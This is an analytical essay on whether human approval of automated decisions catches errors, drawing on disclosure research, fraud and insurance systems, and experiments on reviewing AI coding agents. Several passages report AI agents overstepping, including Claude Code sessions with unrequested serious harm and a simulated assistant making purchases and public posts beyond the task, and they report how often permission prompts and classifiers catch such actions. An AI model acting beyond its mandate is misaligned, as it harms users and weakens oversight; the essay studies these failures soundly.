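People who want real review have proposed several ways to get it. Regulators mostly present these methods as good practice and give few measurements of how much they help.

The most direct remedy is to have the reviewer judge first. The employer could hide the colours, have the manager read an application and record a decision, and only then reveal the score. If the two differed, the manager would look again. The Dutch authority calls a version of this "cognitive forcing" and suggests having reviewers decide several cases before they see any algorithmic input, then comparing the results. It also warns that people rely too heavily on whatever they see first, and that a red score can suggest guilt before anyone has looked at the facts. The EDPS reports that some radiologists already judge an image before they see the AI's assessment, and says this can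 reduce automation bias. However, the manager has to make the whole decision without the tool, so it saves no time in those cases. The method also doesn't suit urgent decisions.

The cost of lower caseloads is more predictable. At ten minutes each, reading the 9,400 applications would take about 1,570 hours, most of a year's work for one full-time employee, compared with 26 hours for the ten-second approvals. Hiring one more recruiter to read every rejected application is not an unreasonable expense for a large employer, and a deployer that says review is impossible may mean that it would rather not pay for it. Review may really be impossible for a platform that makes millions of decisions a day.

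Extra time helps only if the organisation wants reviewers to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The EDPS says many staff processed the notices without proper review because internal policies and targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

Even attentive reviewers may overlook the same problems as their organisation. The EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These results give reason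 to doubt that human corroboration will prevent algorithmic bias, as the unions hope. Review by the employer's own staff seems better suited to catching slips than to correcting a bias that serves the employer.

Explanations of the system's output can also backfire. In a 2021 experiment, also described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of machine recommendations. They chose significantly less accurately when a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

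Another option is a second reviewer. In a sequential check, one person confirms or challenges another's decision, and in a parallel check both decide without seeing each other's answer. The EDPS says the parallel version reduces the influence of the first judgement. It roughly doubles the labour, and both reviewers may skim if each expects the other to be careful. Some organisations keep reviewers alert by planting errors, as airports do when they insert fictional weapons into X-ray images. The Dutch authority suggests mixing in cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the queue is there for a reason.

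Reviewing a sample takes far less time than the other approaches. Suppose the manager carefully reads 300 of the 9,400 rejected applications, chosen at random, which takes 50 hours. If a fault in the tool affects one rejection in a hundred, there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that the sample contains none of the affected applications. If the fault affects only one in a thousand, that chance rises to about 74%. A rare fault that affects one small group, such as candidates with a particular disability, could therefore go unnoticed for years. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

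It also points out that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect, so it may come too late to help the people in the sample. The employer could avoid that by holding the rejection letters until the manager had finished reading. The other 9,100 candidates would still receive a decision no one had reviewed, and the employer would still have to choose what to tell them.

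## The case that disclosure achieves little

It may make little difference to candidates whether the employer tells them that no one read their applications. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines laws that require businesses and professionals to give people standard information for making decisions, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. The two law professors found several hundred such laws in three US states, surveyed the research on their effects, and concluded that the laws generally fail. They accept that information can help people but doubt that requiring its disclosure usually does.

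A sceptic of disclosure can criticise nominal human approval just as strongly. Neither a manager's click nor a sentence in the rejection letter changes which candidates the employer rejects, so lawmakers could ignore both and regulate results. They could have auditors measure how often the tool is wrong, limit its error rate, and make deployers pay for the harm their errors cause. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, however, decline to propose a general replacement for disclosure, because they doubt that any single method could solve all the problems lawmakers have used it for.

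### Noticing, understanding, remembering and using it

For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must require the right information, and the discloser must gather it and present it properly. The recipient must then get through four stages. If 80% of those who reached each stage got through it, only about 41% of recipients would get through all four (0.8^4). The research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider collected suggests that 80% is optimistic.

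- **Noticing.** In one survey, fewer than 1% of patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon.
- **Understanding.** Banks and other financial firms wrote their privacy notices for readers with three or four years of college. Specialists who tried to write a simple guide for prostate cancer patients still produced one too hard for roughly half the population.
- **Remembering.** When researchers asked patients open questions about what they had heard before consenting to treatment, the patients typically recalled about a third of the basic facts.
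- **Using.** Of the people who left investment seminars planning to change their investments, only about 15% did so.

Suppose a red candidate's rejection email includes the sentence "No person reviewed this decision." The candidate will probably notice it if it is near the top, since people read a rejection more closely than a privacy policy. The sentence is easy to read, but its implications are harder to work out. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe people choosing a health plan who took high rates of hospital treatment for pneumonia as a sign that the plan was generous, when it had failed to vaccinate its members. A candidate could similarly conclude that the process was impartial, or that there is no one to appeal to.

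The notice is most likely to fail at the last stage. A borrower who reads about a high fee can go to another lender before signing, but a job candidate reads the notice after being rejected. The candidate's only useful response is to ask for a human reading, which the notice doesn't offer. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against a bare notice, but weaker against one that gives reasons and lets the candidate get a human reading by replying. Even then, the investment seminars suggest that many candidates who mean to reply won't. Those who do will probably be more educated and confident, since Ben-Shahar and Schneider find that disclosure is most useful to people who already need little help.

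They also warn that disclosure can weaken other protections. American courts may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, often because the business hid it. A business that handed over the required form can answer that it hid nothing. An employer that mentions automated screening before people apply might argue that applicants accepted it. That argument would be harder to make if candidates were told only when they were rejected.

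### Advisers who admit a bias

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from experiments on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that advisers who disclose a conflict may give more biased advice, and that the people they advise don't discount the advice enough.

Cain's dissertation details the experiments. In the first, 147 students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their private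 estimates, while advisers whose conflict the estimators knew about suggested values $7.10 above theirs.

One flaw in this experiment was that the students tended to guess too low for the jars, so inflated advice sometimes improved their guesses. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the selling prices of four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers in the disclosure groups wrote out by hand how they earned their money.

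| | Adviser's suggestion | Amount above adviser's own estimate | Estimator's guess | Estimator's pay per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict, no disclosure | $204,331 | $1,142 | $202,529 | $1.86 |
| Hidden conflict | $236,138 | $31,351 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| Disclosed conflict | $255,394 | $51,562 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $14,400 more than those who didn't, but the advice they received was about $19,300 higher. The difference between the two groups' guesses was not statistically significant, but the estimators who knew earned less, and that difference was significant.

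People discount too little partly because they don't know how much to take off, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*, and partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In a further experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that the figure was random, or that its source might have had some motive. The students' answers followed the figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

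FORRT's record of replications lists one successful replication of this work. In 2019 the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimators' guesses, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice, so the finding about advisers is better supported.

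In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. In their review *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) discuss one in which advisers could build a reputation and another in which recipients could punish bad advice. They object that both made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only where there was no disclosure. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could increase or decrease bias, depending on whether advisers thought that clients' interests or their own should come first.

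Disclosure can also pressure the person who hears it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a test on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, they trusted him less, but 42% chose it. Many didn't want to deny him the bonus or imply that he was biased. In another experiment, compliance fell from 84% to 52% when people learned of the conflict of interest from a third party instead of the adviser. A rejected candidate who hopes to apply again may feel similarly awkward about asking the employer to read their application. This is a reason to let candidates ask through a form instead of in conversation with the recruiter.

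### Would a deployer check less?

None of these experiments involved a deployer. Whether their results apply to deployers depends on why disclosure made the advisers' advice worse. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers who expect people to discount their advice inflate it to compensate. An employer has no reason to do this, because a rejection takes effect whether or not the candidate believes it was right.

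The second explanation, moral licensing, seems to fit a deployer better. Advisers who have warned people feel less obliged to protect them. An employer that tells candidates no one read their applications, and lets them appeal, might likewise feel it has been fair to them. It might then stop reading the amber applications or test its tool less often. It could also deny knowing about any particular error, since no one had looked. Cain and Banker think this kind of deniability lets honest people drift into bias.

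On the other hand, an employer can avoid sending the notice by reading the application. *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, found that disclosure can be beneficial when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest. Similarly, an employer embarrassed to write "no one read your application" may decide to read more applications. I expect this to work best while the sentence is still unusual, because employers will be less embarrassed to include it once all their competitors do.

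### When every letter carries a notice

Even a well-designed notice competes with other notices for people's attention. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, compares that attention to a common pasture that lawmakers overgraze because each considers only the problem at hand. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a mortgage form that did well in its tests, but it is one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive when they complete a mortgage, often totaling more than a hundred pages. Someone who applies for 80 jobs could similarly receive dozens of no-review notices and would have little reason to study the last one.

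California's chemical warnings are an example of disclosure that people can hardly use. Under Proposition 65, the state lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm, and companies must warn people whom their products could expose to harmful amounts. Companies that don't may be sued. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported a record 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35 million, and added that no public agency checks how many warnings companies post. Shoppers could hardly tell whether to prefer a product without a warning, because products with or without one might carry a high risk, a low risk or none. The settlements suggest why a cautious company would add a warning it didn't need, though they don't measure how many shoppers have stopped reading the warnings.

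Candidates would learn nothing from a no-review notice if employers put it in every letter. Employers might do so if a regulator fined them for falsely implying that a person had reviewed a decision, but not for falsely implying that no one had. Including the notice would then be safest, even in letters to candidates whose applications a manager had read with care. To prevent this, the regulator would have to penalise both errors.

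### Readers other than the candidate

Disclosure can still work even if almost no candidates read it. A journalist could use it to report that an employer rejected 9,400 people without reading their applications, and a rival employer that does read applications could advertise that. Companies have dropped listed chemicals because of Proposition 65, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, although critics doubt that the law's warnings affect shoppers much.

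Ben-Shahar answers that reliable intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it. That is plausible for a blender, which a product reviewer can buy and test, but much less so for human review, because a journalist usually can't find out whether a manager read a file unless someone inside the company tells them.

Short, standard notices that people see just before they choose do better than long ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and made restaurants cleaner. They warn that lawmakers tend to keep adding to a simple disclosure until it is no longer simple, as happened with food labels. "No person reviewed this decision" is about as simple as a grade, but a diner who sees a bad grade can choose another restaurant, and someone who gets this notice may have no such choice.

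Candidates would be in a similar position to diners if they could go elsewhere. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) ran a version of the coin experiment online and found that disclosure improved people's guesses when they could also get advice from someone unbiased. Access to that adviser mattered more than anything else in the experiment, but people were poor judges of when they needed one. For a rejected candidate, the closest equivalent is to have the application read by someone who hasn't seen the score. Robertson's results suggest that the employer should offer this in the same message as the notice, and perhaps arrange it automatically for candidates just below the threshold.

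### What regulating outcomes would require

If lawmakers regulated error rates instead, candidates wouldn't have to read or do anything. But someone would have to find out how often the tool is wrong, which is difficult in hiring because two careful managers may disagree about the same application. An auditor could have several people judge each application without seeing the tool's score, and report how often they disagreed with one another and with the tool.

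The employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. To learn that, it could interview a few of them at random and hire those who did well. This would take some of the managers' time, but it would reveal mistakes that no one could find by rereading the applications.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose auditors examine 300 of the 9,400 unread rejections and judge nine of them wrong, or 3%. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 1.5% and 5.6%, or roughly 140 to 530 people. Results for small groups would be much less certain. If one candidate in twenty has a disability, the sample will contain about 15 disabled candidates. Even if the auditors found no errors among those 15, the error rate for disabled candidates could still be as high as 18%.

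Robertson's more general objection to rules about the substance of a transaction is that regulators know little about individual cases and businesses find ways around the rules. An employer held to a 3% limit might meet it by improving the easy decisions while continuing to mistreat an unusual group. Even within the limit, the employer could wrongly reject 282 of 9,400 people.

Liability could compensate some people harmed by decisions that received no substantive human review, but only if they sued, and few people sue over a decision they believe a manager considered carefully. A sceptic who wants to rely on liability therefore also needs some form of disclosure, or a regulator that brings claims on behalf of the people harmed.

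## How many errors a nominal approval step catches

Supporters of disclosure assume that a manager who clicks through a queue of approvals catches very few mistakes, while defenders of nominal approval assume the manager catches enough to matter. The most direct test of these assumptions comes from software development, where people may approve an AI system's actions dozens of times a day.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

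Claude Code is an AI coding agent made by Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive as the requests accumulate. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to block risky actions, so the user answers far fewer prompts.

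Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared human approval with a classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

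The testers added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers who saw the command early still approved it.

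With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The experiment's design creates more uncertainty. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't have harmed their own projects, and people may check commands more carefully when their own files are at stake. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

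The experiment also covered only one kind of error, a plainly dangerous command. The classifier is designed to block such commands, whereas people might be better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The 13.6% is therefore some evidence of what ordinary clicking catches, but much weaker evidence of what a careful reviewer could catch.

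Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

### Which approvals people read

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Approval within the same product can be close to automatic at one step and more selective at another.

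A plan shown before work starts gives the user something to disagree with, whereas a permission prompt usually shows a line of code and interrupts work the user wants finished. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while single-line command prompts, the most common kind in practice, give them the least. Some prompts hide the risk completely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run.

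The contrast between plans and commands suggests that people read an approval request when it is rare, they understand it and they have a view on its subject, since it is hard to object to a plan without reading it. The 39% doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans, however. They may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, and most of the commands they approve are probably harmless.

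An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) supports this. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and emails. One group of 34 had to approve or block each of 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, using prompts that described the actions in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the tasks required 94.1% of the time, taking only about eight seconds per prompt.

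That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment, and some of it was arguably welcome. Most of the group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, at least over such a short session. A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

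Errors are much rarer in most real queues, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect, and in one of its studies, where 10% of the items were targets that people had to find, individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling several people's judgements did not help. An approval step is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves.

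Developers' own accounts suggest that even careful people approve some actions with little review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier use might explain part of that gap, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line previews of changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions without a close look, which again suggests that it helps to have something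 concrete to read.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. People may also remove an approval step entirely if they find it pointless. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### Fraud findings, insurance claims and job centres

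As far as the literature here shows, no one has published a comparable experiment on people who approve benefits or insurance decisions as part of their job. Records from several large systems exist, but they are harder to interpret.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud using a computer system called MiDAS. Michigan's unemployment agency (2017) later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made on its own and 44% of the 22,589 that had been referred to an investigator.

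Many accounts of MiDAS, including one by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of more than 20,000 computer-only cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to, and the error was finding that they had intended to commit fraud.

We can't tell from the review how many false accusations the investigators caught, because it covered only people who ended up with a fraud penalty and left out anyone whom an investigator had cleared. Suppose that 85% of the accusations that reached investigators were false, as in the computer-only cases, and that investigators never cleared a real fraudster. They must then have caught about 86% of the false accusations to bring the share of false findings down to 44%. But the computer may have referred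 a different kind of case to them. If only 44% of those accusations were false to begin with, the investigators caught none of the false ones. Either way, nearly 10,000 wrong findings got past a process that included a person.

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to find claims whose diagnosis and procedure codes don't match, which company doctors then reject in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to internal documents that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum.

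Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records. If so, the doctors had the training and authority to change a denial but could not have caught an error that only the patient's file would reveal. One such denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician, as his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal.

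Cigna (2023) disputes much of this account. It says that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, that it covers relatively low-cost procedures, and that no one is refused care because the review happens after treatment. It also says that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, which would make some errors easy to fix. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed in March 2025. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses that August. No one outside the company knows what share of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

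Time pressure also weakens review when it is less extreme. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

The evidence from Poland's system for sorting jobseekers into categories of support is an override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics indicated advisers changed the algorithm's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. It adds that the advisers were overworked and that some of their managers discouraged overrides. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

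### What an override rate can show

A 1% override rate looks like proof of rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would also override 1% of its outputs. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, then:

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

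A reviewer who changes 1% of outputs may be catching every error, if 1% of outputs are wrong, or only one error in ten, if 10% are wrong. In the worst case, the reviewer changes only correct outputs and catches no errors. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous for the same reason, so the planted command was needed to learn how closely people looked.

Poland's low override rate looks worse alongside an official evaluation in which 80% of local job centres said the profiling system should change and 44% called it useless in their daily work. Staff who thought so poorly of the system would presumably have overridden it more often if they had felt free to. In many areas the computer effectively decided, but in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, so some offices may have really reviewed the cases despite the national average of 1%.

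A high override rate would not have proved that review was good, either, because staff can change results for reasons other than correcting mistakes. AlgorithmWatch reports that some staff adjusted results to suit what the jobseeker expected.

### What happens when people try

Most experiments on human oversight involve people who are paying attention. They therefore show roughly how much a deployer could gain by replacing nominal approval with an honest effort at review, and that gain is smaller than one might hope.

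*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

When the AI was better at the task than people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, but when people were better, the combination beat both. In one set of experiments, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better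 at judging when to trust the AI.

The pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 more recent papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving reviewers the part they do best instead of having them repeat the whole decision.

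These averages treat all errors alike. A reviewer who introduces several trivial mistakes but prevents one disaster could still be worth having. But people do not always correct the large errors. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, researchers describe their experiment, in which 292 students predicted other people's scores on a maths test with the help of estimates from an algorithm or from other people. The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. The students were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less.

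The students also chose the algorithm seven percentage points more often when they could adjust its estimates, even though their adjustments did harm. This experiment supports Green's worry that human oversight makes people too comfortable with flawed systems.

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias and partly because disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval steps often require one click to agree but a form to disagree.

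Reviewers who notice an error may also not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. A deployer that measures only how often its reviewers notice errors could therefore overestimate how often they act on them.

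Most of this research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A caseworker who has known the local employers for twenty years might do much better than a student who guesses test scores for an hour, or might have stopped checking the system's recommendations years ago.

### When a weak step is worth its cost

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors stops about 7 and lets 43 through. The table applies the other catch rates to the same 1,000 outputs. The comparison is rough because the tasks were so different.

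| Who checks | Catch rate | Errors stopped, of 50 | Errors let through | Correct outputs challenged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | No figure |
| Paid testers overall | 13.6% | 7 | 43 | No figure |
| Experts rating teaching videos | 44% | 22 | 28 | 95 |
| Non-developers reading plain-language prompts | 59.6% | 30 | 20 | 56 |
| Automated classifier | 89% | 44 or 45 | 5 or 6 | No figure |

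Catching seven errors out of 50 is a poor result, but the step may still be worthwhile if it is quick. At ten seconds per approval, the reviewer spends 2.8 hours on the 1,000 outputs and catches one error for every 147 approvals, or about every 25 minutes. Leaving aside the time lost to false alarms, the step saves time overall if a typical error would take more than 25 minutes to fix. A wrongful rejection or a deleted database takes far longer than that.

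This weakens the argument that the reviewer's time would always be better spent on careful reading. In 2.8 hours, the reviewer could read about 17 outputs for ten minutes each. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one error on average. Careful reading would catch as many errors as the quick approvals only if about 40% of the outputs the reviewer read were wrong. Appealed decisions can have an error rate that high. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan unemployment agency decisions that came before them. A random sample can still be worth reading because it may reveal a fault in the system that the deployer can fix for everyone.

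The 25-minute figure also depends on the reviewer catching 13.6% of the errors. If the evidence of an error isn't on the screen, as former employees say was the case with Cigna's denials, the catch rate for that kind of error is close to zero, and even a one-second approval is wasted time.

A good automated check makes human approval much harder to justify. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 6 commands out of 1,053 that the classifier would have allowed. At that rate, with 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs, adding a reviewer to the classifier would catch one more error in about 3,500 approvals. Those approvals would be worthwhile only if catching that error saved nearly ten hours of work. Reviewers might add more where they catch different kinds of error from the classifier, so a deployer would need to test this on its own decisions.

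A nominal approval step can also do harm if it makes other people check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effects of misplaced trust, though with AI models as the reviewers. Some were told that a drafter made errors 3% of the time when the true figure was 30%. These reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate let none through. By the experiment's accounting, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. An employer that believes its managers are checking every rejection could similarly neglect to test its screening tool.

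*Counting the Bandages* also offers a rule for deciding when to drop review of a given kind of output. A deployer should work out the error rate below which review isn't worth doing and divide three by that rate. Before dropping review, it should audit roughly that many outputs of that kind without finding an error. For a rate of 1%, that means 300 outputs.

Removing the hiring manager's click on the red candidates would probably lose little. The mistakes that matter are in the applicants' answers, which the manager has on the screen but doesn't read, so the catch rate is probably closer to Cigna's than to the testers'. A payments clerk may do far more good in the same ten seconds, because the clerk sees every sum and can stop a payment with three extra zeros.

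## What people do when they learn that no one reviewed their case

An employer that drops a weak approval step stops catching the few errors that step caught. Telling candidates that no one read their applications can make up for this only if more wrongly rejected candidates challenge the result and someone then corrects it. Candidates may think a process is unfair and still not challenge it, or challenge it and lose. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that studies of people subject to automated decisions have mostly measured whether they think the process is fair. We therefore know more about that than about whether they challenge decisions or get them corrected.

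### How fair the decision seems

In 2019 Amsterdam proposed an AI system to help its staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property and could face such a system. Nineteen judged the system's competence by how much the AI decided on its own, and eight expected civil servants to correct its mistakes.

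The researchers then showed 223 other people one of eight versions of the system. In half the versions, the AI's assessment alone triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other half, a civil servant reviewed the AI's output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated this mixed arrangement as more able and more benevolent than full automation, and as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. But both arrangements averaged below zero for benevolence on a scale from −3 to 3, with −0.5 for the mixed version and −1.7 for the automated one.

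Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between mixed and fully automated decisions. One, by Yurrita's group, was about loans. In the other, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants learned that they had passed or failed a qualification test. Some read that an algorithm made the final decision, and others that its decision then received case-by-case consideration. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that neither experiment found a difference because the humans only supervised the AI, while the civil servant in their later study made the decision. In that later study, they also measured people's views of the decision-maker before asking about fairness, which may have affected the answers.

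The civil servant in the 2025 experiment did a substantive review, so the result shows that people prefer real review to none, but not what they think of a nominal approval step.

Two other experiments come closer. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Each participant read about one of four arrangements.

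| Who decides | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the computer's | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who usually relies on the computer and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| A computer that no human can override | 4.64 |

Participants thought a human who usually followed the computer was about as fair as a human working alone. That arrangement differed from full automation by only 0.2 points, though the difference was statistically significant.

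The other experiments concerned courts. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's, but the gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. It disappeared even when the review was minimal, although among Black liberals it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn that this finding raises the risk of humanwashing. The experiment described the judge's review as either thorough or brief, according to a seminar announcement (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

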